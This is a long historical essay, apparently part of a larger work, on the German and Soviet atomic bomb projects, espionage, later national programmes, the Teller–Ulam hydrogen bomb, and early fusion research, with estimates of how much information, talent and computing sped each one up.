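About a quarter of Germany's physics professors had to leave in 1933, after the Nazis came to power. Popp and de Klerk doubt that this determined the project's outcome, because the remaining scientists were capable of all the work the project required. Frisch and Peierls had learned physics in the same tradition as these scientists, from many of the same teachers, and Heisenberg could surely have matched their calculation.

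Frisch and Peierls's main contribution was to ask the right question about a bomb, and as refugees they had strong reason to pursue it. The scientists who stayed in Germany believed they were ahead of everyone else, and raising the subject was dangerous. Esau warned them that if they talked too much about a bomb, they would spend the next two years behind barbed wire.

The dismissals also removed people who might have challenged Heisenberg. He believed that a reactor would settle at a stable temperature by itself. He was wrong, and if one of his experiments had sustained a chain reaction, the mistake could have killed the people running it. Nobody corrected him during the war, which Popp and de Klerk attribute to his prestige. Oppenheimer also had great prestige, but Rabi and Bacher talked him out of having the scientists join the army.

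The lack of commitment and industrial support probably did the project more harm than the loss of talent. It employed no graduate engineers and had hardly any help from industry apart from the firm that processed its uranium. If every émigré had returned in 1939, the army might have had its own version of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum by 1940, but it would still have needed a company like DuPont, and far more uranium, to make plutonium. Extra copies of Heisenberg would have helped less than the émigrés, because the copies would all have pictured the bomb as a runaway reactor and most would presumably have preferred to work on cosmic rays.

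## The Soviet bomb and the value of knowing it could be done

Before their countries went to war, Soviet physicists understood the uranium bomb better than German physicists did. Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich began studying fission chain reactions in Leningrad in 1939. In 1941, starting from the formula that Peierls had published, they estimated the critical mass at 10 kilograms, the same figure as the MAUD Committee's. The German invasion that June stopped nearly all the work before they could publish the result. The historian David Holloway, who interviewed Khariton and several colleagues, describes this early work in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

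The Soviet government soon had the British findings as well. John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union, sent a summary of the MAUD report in September or October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Ord notes that Soviet physicists also guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, because the names of prominent scientists had started to disappear from the journals. On 28 September 1942, eleven days after Groves took over the Manhattan Project, Stalin signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

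Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of the Soviet project in early 1943, doubted that he could finish a bomb during the war. He had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff that year, and recruiting was slow. In May 1945 he and Beria asked for only 400 more people. Stalin made the project a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and told Kurchatov a few months later to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

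The Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb in August 1949. According to The New York Review of Books, many Western soldiers and politicians had expected this to take many years, so the speed alarmed them. Kurchatov was nevertheless behind schedule, since he had originally promised a bomb for 1947.

Four things might explain why the crash programme took only four years: the proof that a bomb would work, the stolen British and American research, the state's power to direct labour and materials, and the ability of Kurchatov, Khariton, Zeldovich and their colleagues.

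### The reactor that physicists had ruled out

In 1940 Soviet physicists correctly worked out how well graphite slows neutrons, a measurement that misled the Germans and the British. But they assumed that the uranium and the moderator had to form a uniform mixture. They correctly calculated that such a mixture would not sustain a chain reaction with natural uranium, and concluded that every reactor would need enriched uranium. That put reactors out of reach until someone built an enrichment plant.

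In March 1943 Soviet intelligence learned, possibly from the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, that the British and Americans were working on reactors that used natural uranium. According to Ord, Kurchatov's physicists then considered other arrangements and almost at once found the lattice, in which the uranium is divided into separate lumps. Fermi and Szilard had taken only days to find it in July 1939.

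The physicists already had the ability to find the lattice, but they had no reason to doubt their assumption until they learned that others were using natural uranium. Extra copies of them in 1940 would probably have started from the same assumption and repeated the same correct calculation.

The episode is an imperfect test of how much it helps to know that something can be done, because the physicists may have had more than a hint. That spring an unidentified spy also passed on summaries of 237 American research papers, some of them about reactor design.

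The hint also saved less time than it might seem. Without it, the Soviet physicists would have learned of their mistake at most 29 months later, from the Smyth report of August 1945, which covered reactors. The hint let them start experiments and plan for the right materials, but in 1943 they had only a couple of tonnes of uranium, and a graphite reactor needed about 50. Their first reactor did not run until December 1946.

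### Waiting for uranium

The Manhattan Project could buy rich ore from the Belgian Congo, but in August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where their uranium would come from. Nobody had developed the known deposits in Central Asia, and the old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia could not supply much. American troops had also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the part of Germany that the Soviet Union was due to occupy.

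Khariton was in the group that Moscow sent to Germany in May 1945 to see what was left. He and the physicist Isaak Kikoin found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton later said that, according to Kurchatov, the oxide saved a year in building the experimental reactor. This estimate is second-hand, and finishing the reactor a year earlier did not necessarily bring the bomb forward by a full year. But the estimate fits the rest of the timetable, since prospectors discovered the large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge, in the Soviet zone of Germany, only in 1946, and miners then had to dig out the ore.

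A comparison with the American dates shows where the extra time went:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale effort begins | September 1942 | August 1945 |
| First reactor runs | December 1942 | December 1946 |
| First test of a plutonium bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| From full-scale effort to first reactor | 3 months | 16 months |
| From first reactor to test | 31 months | 32 months |
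| Total | 34 months | 48 months |

The Soviet programme took 14 months longer than the American one, and 13 of those extra months came before the first reactor. The Americans' three months to a first reactor makes them look faster than they were, because Fermi had been building experimental piles for years. But Kurchatov's laboratory had also been at work since 1943, and its most obvious shortage was uranium.

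The two programmes took almost exactly the same time to get from a first reactor to a first test. The Americans had to invent a working implosion bomb during those months, while Khariton had a detailed description of one from the start. The description did not get him to a test any sooner, probably because he still had to wait for plutonium. Soviet engineers had to shut down their first production reactor for a long period because of trouble with plutonium production, and the war had destroyed much of the country's industry. If Khariton had had American factories, the description might have saved him more time.

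### How much time the spies saved

In 1944 Kurchatov mentioned that his latest batch of material from the spies came to about 3,000 pages, and another Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000. He wrote to the official Mikhail Pervukhin that the material let his scientists skip "many very labor-intensive phases" of the work, according to a profile of Holloway by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

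Holloway puts the time saved at months or even years. Ord gives one to two years as the usual estimate, and in 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two. Richard Rhodes, a historian of the atomic and hydrogen bombs, also favours two years, mainly because Soviet physicists learned about the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945.

Rhodes's reason is weaker than it looks, because Kurchatov had very few people and hardly any uranium between those dates and could make only limited use of what he knew. The information about the bomb itself probably saved more time. The Smyth report left out implosion, but Fuchs, who reached Los Alamos in 1944, supplied a detailed account of it. He also revealed that reactor-made plutonium releases too many stray neutrons for a gun-type bomb. Kurchatov's scientists had no plutonium of their own to measure. If they had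 planned a plutonium gun and discovered the problem only when their production reactor was running, they might have lost about a year, the time Los Alamos needed to replace its own design.

A saving of one year therefore seems easier to defend than two. If a programme took four years but would otherwise have taken five, the speed-up is 1.25. A saving of two years would make it 1.5. Kurchatov's estimate that the German uranium saved a year also gives 1.25, if the bomb itself came a year sooner as a result. These savings can't simply be added together, because knowing sooner how to build a reactor is of little use without the uranium to put in it.

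Soviet intelligence also learned from what the Americans tried to hide. The first edition of the Smyth report contained a sentence about fission products that can stop a reactor, the problem that had shut down Hanford's B Reactor. The Americans removed that sentence from the second edition. According to Ord, the Soviets compared the two editions sentence by sentence, and the omission alerted them to the problem's importance.

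### The argument over credit

In the 1990s, Russian scientists and intelligence officers argued bitterly over who deserved credit for the Soviet bomb. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that national pride was at stake as well as the standing of two institutions, because the dispute raised the question of whether Russian scientists had made a real contribution or Russia would always have to borrow or steal from the West.

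*Dividing the glory of the fathers* (1993), an article on the spies' role, drew on unpublished material from Colonel Vladimir Barkovsky of the intelligence services. In *The Khariton version* (1993), Khariton and Smirnov rejected the claim that the spies were responsible for the bomb. *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993) reports that they made the same case in a lecture at the Kurchatov Institute, pointing to Soviet nuclear physics before 1941. A senior intelligence official quoted in The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* conceded that the physicists had done most of the work.

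Most of the scientists were poorly placed to judge how much the intelligence helped. Kurchatov could not tell them where his information came from, so many assumed that another Soviet group had been working on the same problem, and he gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Khariton did know the source, and he still maintained that his people had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. An official wondered why he needed as many as 70 staff for the new weapons laboratory, but he ended up needing many times that number.

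Khariton's statement is compatible with a saving of a year. His team had to check everything, but it did not have to explore every alternative. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and his co-author Graham Spinardi find that Fuchs's documents and the Smyth report gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. (Holloway, on the other hand, describes the Soviet Union as pursuing every path.)

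MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of the remaining work to the need for tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by doing something and cannot fully write down. Soviet engineers knew what the finished bomb looked like, but they still had to learn how to make its parts reliably. In 1948 the laboratory had to bring in an experienced mechanical engineer, General N. L. Dukhov, because the scientists knew too little about production.

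Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had similar trouble in 1953. It had full access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first two bombs failed. Livermore is an imperfect test because its scientists deliberately chose unfamiliar designs. The first Soviet, British, French and Chinese tests all succeeded, so inexperience seems to delay success rather than prevent it. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), reaches much the same conclusion. He cites press reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs, and finds that this help barely sped up Pakistan's programme.

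The Soviet physicists' ability still mattered, partly because someone had to recognise the value of what the spies had sent. The MAUD summary had been in Moscow for about a year when Kurchatov first saw the British material in late 1942. He reported that it was clearly the work of very good physicists and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought. Holloway thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb without espionage, but more slowly. There is little evidence that a more brilliant group would have tested a bomb much before August 1949, given the uranium shortage and the trouble at the production reactor.

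### What Hiroshima changed

Ord calls the fact that a bomb was feasible "a single bit of information". Before August 1945, a government that paid for a bomb programme risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. The German army declined to take that risk in 1942. After Hiroshima, governments knew that enough money and effort would produce a weapon, and roughly how many years it would take.

Stalin's behaviour is good evidence that a demonstration persuades governments more than a report does. Before Hiroshima, he had a great deal of intelligence about the American project, and Beria had received a forecast of the July test date that was wrong by only six days. Yet the Soviet programme was still mostly laboratory work. Two weeks after the bombing, it became the state's highest priority, although Kurchatov had learned very little new physics in the meantime.

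Hiroshima was also a threat, however. Soviet officials who were with Stalin at the Potsdam conference that July remembered him worrying that the Americans would use the bomb to shape the post-war settlement. The war was also ending, which freed people and materials for other work. Stalin might have reacted less strongly if a friendly country had proved in peacetime that a bomb was feasible, so knowing that it could be built does not explain the whole change.

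Once Stalin had decided, the state could send hundreds of thousands of people to dig ore and build plants. Most of this work could be done in parallel, and without it the uranium shortage would have lasted much longer. But the state could not produce the plutonium in 1947, the year Kurchatov had promised it. Its leaders also did not understand the work they were directing. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score.

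### The later programmes

MacKenzie and Spinardi give start and test dates for the countries that followed:

| Country | Start | What the start date refers to | First test | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | Full-scale weapons programme | 1945 | 3 years |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Crash programme after Hiroshima | 1949 | 4 years |
| Britain | 1947 | Start of its own bomb project | 1952 | 5 years |
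| France | 1955 | Founding of two weapons research centres | 1960 | 5 years |
| China | About 1955 | Approximate start of the weapons programme | 1964 | About 9 years |

How long a programme took depends a good deal on the start date chosen. The Soviet programme took seven years counting from Stalin's 1942 directive, and the French one took six counting from the government's 1954 commitment.

Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and the Soviet Union had only documents. The British scientists wrote a manual from memory that they hoped would spare them most of the American work. Fuchs, who remembered the details very well because of his spying, helped to write it. In 1944 British planners expected a post-war atomic research centre to need fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme had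 more than 5,000 non-industrial staff. Other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled people, and the country had less money for making fissile material. The Soviet Union's faster progress suggests that top priority was worth at least as much as first-hand experience.

The British test of October 1952 encouraged France, where many people had thought that only a superpower could build a bomb, by weakening that belief. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb in 1957 but never delivered one, and it withdrew its experts in 1960. The Chinese programme involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants trained to find and refine uranium.

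None of these programmes gathered as many famous scientists as Los Alamos did, yet three of the four finished within two years of the American time. Perhaps the Manhattan Project did not need so many exceptional people, or perhaps the later programmes needed them less because the Americans had already shown which problems could be solved and published some of the answers. The dates fit both explanations, because the only country to build a bomb before anyone had shown it was possible did so with exceptional scientists.

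The dates show that knowing a bomb could be built did not make building one quick. Every country that followed the United States knew this from the start, and some had descriptions of a working design, but none beat the American time of three years, which Wellerstein still calls the world record. A country that gave the work the same priority and had the same wealth as wartime America might well have been faster, but no follower has been in that position.

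## The hydrogen bomb, 1942–1955

Until November 1952 nobody knew that a hydrogen bomb would work. Such a bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which begins only at temperatures that a fission bomb can produce. The American designers had an experienced laboratory at Los Alamos and, after January 1950, the president's backing. But they had no workable design until almost nine years after they took up the problem. They tested that design less than twenty months later.

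### The Super

The idea of a hydrogen bomb came from Enrico Fermi. In 1941, walking back from lunch with Edward Teller in New York, he wondered whether an atomic bomb could ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen with one neutron in its nucleus. Deuterium comes from ordinary water, so it is far cheaper than plutonium, and a bomb that burned it could be much more powerful than an atomic bomb. Teller did some calculations and concluded that the deuterium would not ignite. According to *Igniting The Light Elements* (Fitzpatrick, 1998), a history of fusion research at Los Alamos, he and the physicist Emil Konopinski set out to prove this early in 1942, but their results persuaded them that it would.

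At the Berkeley meeting that summer, Oppenheimer's theorists turned eagerly from the fission bomb to Teller's proposal. Robert Serber remembered Teller arriving every morning with a bright idea, which Bethe would refute overnight. Bethe pointed out that the hot fuel would radiate its energy away too quickly. Konopinski suggested adding tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that ignites more easily, but tritium is extremely rare in nature and expensive to make.

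The physicists called this design the Super. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos after the war, recalled that the drawings hardly changed between 1945 and 1951.

From the spring of 1944, Teller and a few colleagues at Los Alamos spent nearly all their time on the Super, while the rest of the laboratory worked on fission bombs. They reviewed their results at a conference in April 1946 and thought the design would probably work. They relied partly on a calculation they had run on the ENIAC computer in 1945–46, but it left out several important effects.

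By then most of the scientists were going home. In *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954 and published in 1982, Bethe recalled that the theoretical division shrank from over thirty scientists to eight in 1946. He also reported an estimate that fusion took up about half of the division's work between 1946 and 1949. Teller, however, wrote in 1952 that fusion research had almost stood still from the spring of 1946 until January 1950. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because half of such a small division was only a few people.

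### Ulam's check

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 revived interest in the Super. Teller and Los Alamos called for a faster programme. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee, led by Oppenheimer, opposed an all-out effort, but on 31 January 1950 President Truman told the commission to go ahead. The programme still relied largely on theory from 1946.

Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician at Los Alamos, decided on his own initiative to check it. He and his colleague Cornelius Everett wanted to know how much tritium was needed to ignite the deuterium. They used the Monte Carlo method, which estimates the outcome of a process by following a sample of particles and choosing at random what happens to each one. Von Neumann had planned to use the method on electronic computers, but Ulam and Everett did the calculations by hand, with slide rules.

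By the end of February 1950 they had found that Teller's estimate of the tritium needed was much too low. Josephine Elliott, Françoise Ulam and Joan Houston then worked through a second case with far more tritium, in which the fuel still did not ignite. Von Neumann, his wife Klari and several colleagues ran a separate check on ENIAC that spring and summer, and their results agreed.

That summer Fermi and Ulam asked whether the deuterium would keep burning if something did ignite it. Miriam Planck and Elliott did all the arithmetic. They tried four sets of assumptions, and in each calculation the reaction died out.

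These calculations were rough. In his May 1952 *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, Bethe noted that a definite answer still required a full machine calculation, which nobody had yet run. But he thought the Super would be impractical even if it worked.

Los Alamos spent much of 1950 preparing a fusion experiment for the following spring, although the experiment's main purpose had largely disappeared. Teller proposed one complicated scheme after another to rescue the Super. According to Bethe, Teller was desperate between October 1950 and January 1951.

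### The idea of 1951

The solution came partly from work on fission bombs. Ulam was studying how to use fissile material more economically when he thought of using one bomb to compress the material of another. He realised that the same approach might work for fusion fuel, and took the idea to Teller, who suggested compressing the fuel with radiation from the fission bomb. The details remain secret, but the general idea was to compress the fuel strongly before burning it.

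Ulam and Teller issued a joint report on 9 March 1951. In April Teller, helped by the young physicist Frederic de Hoffmann, added a second part explaining why compressed fuel would release energy faster than it lost it. Los Alamos took up the design almost at once. In June the commission's scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, met in Princeton and unanimously supported the design.

On 1 November 1952 the laboratory tested a device called Mike on a Pacific island. It exploded with a force of about ten million tons of TNT and destroyed the island. Mike weighed about 80 tons and needed refrigeration to keep its deuterium liquid, so it was a test of the idea rather than a usable weapon.

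Finding a workable idea took about 104 months from the Berkeley meeting, and turning it into a test took another 20.

### Who deserved the credit

Ulam and Teller disliked each other, and they soon disagreed about who had done what. Even the date of Ulam's suggestion is uncertain. Bethe put it in December 1950 and Ulam in early January 1951. In the National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015), Ken Ford, a physicist who worked on the bomb, says it was almost certainly February. The date matters because Teller later said he already knew the answer by mid-January, and probably in December.

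In 1955 Teller was fairly generous about sharing credit. Time's *National Affairs* quotes him as saying he was receiving "certainly too much credit and perhaps too much blame". By 1979 he gave Ulam no credit for the invention. In his later years, Ulam used to tell stories over lunch that made Teller's role sound minimal.

In *The spark of the Super*, Chadwick (2026) collected the opinions of scientists who had worked on the bomb and turned them into percentages, a calculation he jokes no professional historian would be foolish enough to attempt. On average, the scientists gave Teller about two-thirds of the credit and Ulam one-third. But their opinions varied widely. Two of Teller's former students gave him all the credit, while another colleague gave it all to Ulam.

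Richard Garwin, who helped design Mike, said that Ulam deserved credit for "provoking Teller to do a real calculation", after which Teller "thought of something everyone should have known". In *The Teller–Ulam Innovation at 75*, Chadwick suggests also crediting Fermi, Konopinski and de Hoffmann with the invention.

However the credit is divided, the people involved contributed different things. Ulam showed that the old design, the Super, would fail, and then suggested compression while working on another problem. Teller refused to give up on fusion and saw how useful Ulam's suggestion could be. Bethe admired Teller's inventiveness but agreed with a magazine article that nine out of ten of Teller's ideas were useless and that he needed people with better judgement to pick out the tenth. A hundred copies of Teller in 1950 would probably have produced many more schemes for saving the Super,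 possibly including the right idea, but they would have needed someone else to identify it.

### Were there lost years?

Teller believed that the United States could have had the bomb much sooner. Bethe wrote his 1952 history partly to answer this complaint, and in it he called the invention "largely accidental" and traced it to three pieces of luck or inspiration. Los Alamos had several options for its 1951 experiment and happened to choose one in which radiation heated and compressed the fuel. This led people to think about fusion at high density, and Teller took the idea much further than anyone else had. Finally, Ulam proposed his method of compression at just the right time. Bethe concluded that harder work probably could not have produced the invention sooner.

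Teller replied in August 1952 that the new design was "a relatively slight modification of ideas generally known in 1946" (quoted in Gorelik, 2020, *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*). Physicists had discussed using radiation at the 1946 conference, which Bethe had missed. Teller also complained that the programme had moved "at much too slow a rate" for seven years.

The two men repeated their arguments in 1954 at the hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance. Bethe compared Teller's idea to the discovery of relativity, though not in importance, and called it a stroke of genius that nobody could have planned. Teller said it was neither a great nor a brilliant achievement. He thought that if Fermi, Bethe and others had stayed at Los Alamos and worked on the problem, one of them would have found this idea or another, and the country would have had the bomb in 1947.

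Teller belittled his own invention while Bethe, his critic, praised it, and each position suited its holder's politics. If the idea was easy, Los Alamos and the government had wasted years and Teller had been right to demand a second weapons laboratory, whereas nobody was to blame for the wait if it took a stroke of genius. Bethe had also hoped at first to prove that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, and he admitted that he wrote his 1954 account in some anger.

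Teller's date of 1947 is hard to believe. He looked for a design with more conviction than anyone else and knew the ideas of 1946 as well as anyone, yet he did not find the answer until 1951. In 1946 he himself wrote that the Super would take much more scientific effort than the first fission bomb. Fermi or Bethe might have succeeded where he failed, but most people in 1946 thought the Super would work, so a larger group would probably have spent its time improving that design.

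Bethe also argued that having the idea earlier would have been of limited use. A hydrogen bomb needs an efficient fission bomb to start it, and he thought Los Alamos did not understand fission bombs well enough until 1950 or 1951. Los Alamos also needed more theorists and better computers than it had in the late 1940s. He therefore denied that there were "three lost years from 1946 to 1949".

This argument is persuasive about 1947 but less so about the years just before 1951. Truman's order and the Mike test were 33 months apart. If Ulam and Teller had reported their idea on the day of the order, and the laboratory had still needed 20 months to go from report to test, the test would have come 13 months earlier, a speed-up by a factor of about 1.65. The actual speed-up would have been smaller, since some of the computers the designers used did not yet exist in 1950.

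After the invention, the work could not have gone much faster. The test took place in November 1952, and Teller had wanted to hold it four to six months earlier. But in March 1952 the theorists discovered an unexpected problem that forced a major redesign, which they finished only just in time. Bethe wrote that the test would very probably have failed on Teller's schedule. Teller had left Los Alamos by then, after its director, Norris Bradbury, passed him over as head of the fusion programme. Garwin thought that the work would have taken longer if Teller had stayed, because Teller could not stop proposing changes.

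### How far computers limited the work

Designing the hydrogen bomb depended on calculation even more than designing the implosion bomb had. Testing a whole device was very expensive, and until 1951 nobody had used a bomb to produce even a small fusion reaction of the right kind. In 1952 Bethe judged that the programme's speed depended on theoretical work more than progress in any other field did.

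In 1949 von Neumann estimated that a full calculation for the Super would take 24 to 30 hours on the computer he was building at Princeton. People working by hand would need about four years, so the computer would be more than a thousand times faster for that calculation.

Von Neumann had hoped to finish the computer by the end of 1949, but it was still not ready in mid-1951. Bethe reports that the theorists had planned their calculation by September 1948 and had nearly finished the mathematics by December 1949. No adequate machine was available until mid-1952, and by then the best ones were in use for the new design.

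The lack of a computer seems to have caused a much shorter delay than the two and a half years this suggests. Ulam and Everett got a good enough answer by hand only about two months after the mathematics was ready. A fast machine in December 1949 could have saved those two months, and perhaps the further months that people spent confirming the result.

A fast machine in 1946 might have saved much more time, provided that the physicists had used it to include the effects they had left out. ENIAC, the best computer in the world that year, had helped to make them too optimistic. They could also have managed without a new machine. Von Neumann had outlined the Monte Carlo method for computers in 1947, and two determined mathematicians could perhaps have tried a rough version by hand within a year or so. Instead, in many of its reports, the laboratory put off the full calculation until "adequate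 fast computing machines become available". Expecting a much better computer may have discouraged people from making a cruder check that would have been good enough.

Bethe did not think that physicists would have found the new idea any sooner if they had known by the autumn of 1949 that the Super would fail. But he also believed that despair over the Super drove Teller to an invention that he might not have made in a calmer state of mind. If so, an earlier disproof could have brought on the despair sooner, and possibly the invention too. It could equally have ended the programme, because there was little political pressure to continue before the Soviet test of 1949, and Bethe thought that the results of 1950 would have made almost any scientist other than Teller give up.

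Computers made a much clearer difference to the design of Mike. SEAC, at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington, started up in 1950 and could store about five kilobytes. From 1951 the fusion programme used a large part of its time. John Wheeler's group at Princeton used SEAC and a UNIVAC still on the factory floor in Philadelphia to calculate how the fuel would burn. Los Alamos finished its own computer, MANIAC, in early 1952. According to Bethe, these computers did in days what would have taken weeks on ENIAC, or months by the methods Los Alamos used in 1947. He said that the rapid progress after June 1951 would have been impossible without them.

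Even then, the number of people available to prepare problems limited what the machines could do. Mark told a congressional committee in 1950 that preparing a problem took longer than running it. That August, Teller and Wheeler complained that theoretical analysis was holding up the whole programme and blamed a "shortage of the right men". The theoretical division grew from 22 to 35 scientists during 1950. More theorists could have prepared more calculations, so adding them would have helped more here than at Hanford, where the builders were waiting for concrete and graphite.

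### The Soviet route

Soviet physicists went through much the same sequence a few years later:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins on the first concept | 1942 | 1946 |
| Calculations discredit it | 1950 | Late 1953 |
| Physicists find the two-stage idea | March 1951 | 1954 |
| First full-scale test | November 1952 | November 1955 |

The first Soviet concept was the American one. According to Gorelik, a historian of Soviet physics, Zeldovich's group worked from 1946 on a design called the Tube, which derived from intelligence about the Super. In April 1948 a further report from Fuchs persuaded Stalin to expand the work. That June a second group joined the project, led by the physicist Igor Tamm and including the 27-year-old Andrei Sakharov.

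Within two months Sakharov had come to doubt the Tube and invented a different design, the Layer Cake. Another member of the group, Vitaly Ginzburg, proposed a solid fuel that autumn, two years before the Americans thought of it. The Soviet Union tested the Layer Cake in August 1953. Lewis Strauss, by then head of the American commission, called it a true hydrogen bomb, but Bethe, who chaired the committee that analysed the results, said it was not.

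Fuchs's 1948 report also described using radiation to compress fuel. Zeldovich read it and missed the idea's importance. Sakharov was already thinking about compression and might have understood it, but he never saw the report. In March 1949 Beria refused to let Tamm read the intelligence, so as not to draw "unnecessary persons" to it. Sakharov worked out the two-stage design himself in 1954, after the Soviet Union had finally abandoned the Tube, and the country tested it less than two years later.

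Gorelik thinks this history supports Teller. It at least weakens Bethe's claim that the discovery was an accident. Bethe wrote in 1952 that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Russians had followed a similar course, and within about two years they did. In both countries, physicists found the right idea soon after giving up the wrong one, which suggests that an earlier disproof could have saved time. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the Mike test had shown Soviet physicists that a very large hydrogen bomb was possible.

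Zeldovich's mistake is evidence against Teller's claim that the step from the ideas of 1946 to the design of 1951 was slight. Zeldovich was one of the ablest physicists in the Soviet Union and had the central suggestion in front of him for more than five years, so he should have been able to take a slight step. Secrecy probably also delayed the Soviet programme, though by less than five years, since in 1949 it had only just tested its first fission bomb and would have needed better ones to set off a two-stage device.

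### Castle Bravo

The last American surprise came after the idea had already been shown to work. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll, the United States exploded its first deliverable hydrogen bomb. According to a photograph caption in the reprint of Bethe's *1950* (2025), the designers expected an explosion equal to six million tons of TNT, but it reached fifteen million.

The designers were experienced, and Bethe recalled that they had pushed the new computers to their limits in preparing the Castle tests. Yet their forecast for Bravo fell 60 per cent short of the actual yield, compared with 30 per cent for Mike. The usual explanation is that they had neglected a nuclear reaction in part of the fuel, and that this reaction contributed a great deal to the yield. A faster computer would not have prevented the mistake, because nobody had put the reaction into the calculation,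 and the designers learned of it from the explosion.

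## Controlled fusion and the nuclear-powered aircraft: programmes that stalled

The atomic and hydrogen bombs are famous because they worked. The laboratories that developed them also tried to generate electricity from fusion and to fly an aircraft on nuclear power, but did neither on time. Fusion research has gone on for 75 years without producing a power plant. The aircraft programme ran for 15 years, cost about $1 billion and never flew an aircraft on nuclear power.

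### Project Sherwood

American fusion research began around 1951 inside the nuclear weapons programme and took the name Project Sherwood around the end of 1953, according to the Sherwood Fusion Theory Conference's *Sherwood's roots*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory dates the launch to soon after March 1951, when Argentina's president announced that his country's scientists had controlled fusion. The claim was false, but it prompted the Princeton astronomer Lyman Spitzer to think about how fusion could be controlled. The government kept the work secret until 1958, partly because neutrons from fusion could be used to make fissile material.

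Many of the people involved in fusion research came from the bomb programmes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion* describes how Herbert York, the laboratory's first director, lectured on fusion in 1952 to recruit physicists for weapons and fusion research. Philip Abelson, who had developed thermal diffusion for the Navy, led a review of Sherwood in 1962. Samuel Allison, who had chaired the Cowpuncher Committee at Los Alamos, led another in 1965 until his death that September.

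Fusion is harder to start than fission. A neutron has no electric charge, so it enters a uranium nucleus easily, but two hydrogen nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide at great speed. *AEC Policy and Action Paper on Controlled Thermonuclear Research* (Bishop, Dean and Post, 2011), a review prepared for Congress in 1965 and later reprinted in a journal, gives the necessary temperature as over 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Its nuclei move at more than 1,000 miles a second and would reach the wall of their container in less than a millionth of a second.

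A hydrogen bomb has to hold its fuel together only for an instant, but a power plant has to hold it until fusion has released more energy than was used to heat the fuel. The denser the plasma, the less time this takes. Plasma at about 1/100,000 of the density of air must stay in place for more than a second, while plasma a hundred times denser needs only a hundredth of a second.

A magnetic field can hold a plasma because charged particles spiral along the field instead of crossing it, but in a straight tube they escape at the ends. Bending the tube into a ring removes the ends but makes the field weaker towards the outer wall, so the plasma pushes out on that side. Princeton worked on the stellarator, which twists the field so that each particle spends time near both walls and its drifts cancel out. Livermore kept the straight tube and strengthened the field at both ends to reflect particles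 back. Los Alamos worked on the pinch, in which a strong current through the plasma creates a magnetic field that squeezes it.

### ZETA and the instabilities

The early forecasts were optimistic. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades.

In January 1958 British physicists announced that they had probably produced fusion in ZETA, a large ring-shaped pinch machine at Harwell. They had detected neutrons, which fusion releases, and John Cockcroft, the laboratory's director, told reporters he was 90 per cent certain that fusion had produced them. They withdrew the claim in May. The neutrons came from a small number of particles that instabilities in the plasma had accelerated, rather than from plasma that was hot throughout. The mistake was embarrassing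 but delayed the field little, because better measurements corrected it within four months.

The instabilities themselves were a much bigger problem. Bishop and colleagues report that ring-shaped pinches proved "hopelessly unstable", and that theorists had predicted this. Physicists dropped the approach after devoting a large part of the world's fusion effort to it. The stellarator's trouble was harder to foresee. Plasma leaked out of Princeton's largest machine far faster than it should have, and in 1965 nobody yet understood why.

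### Building machines and choosing them

Bishop and colleagues write that the time needed to prepare experiments limited the pace of the work, and that getting the results usually took much less time. Some experiments needed several years of work on magnets, vacuum equipment or electrical storage before anyone could start building them. They thought that if a physicist had a "magic wand" that could create any magnetic field and plasma at will, finding the main answers would probably take a matter of months.

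On this view, more theorists would have done little except wait. But one of the review's own examples is evidence against this. Physicists can shape the magnets of a mirror machine so that the field grows stronger in every direction away from the plasma, which pushes the plasma back if it moves sideways. Although Bishop and colleagues call the idea obvious, an American proposal for it appeared only in 1958, seven years after the American programme began. Soviet physicists made the first definitive test just three years later, in 1961. Early experiments may have been necessary to show how serious the problem was, but better thinking could probably have saved some of those seven years.

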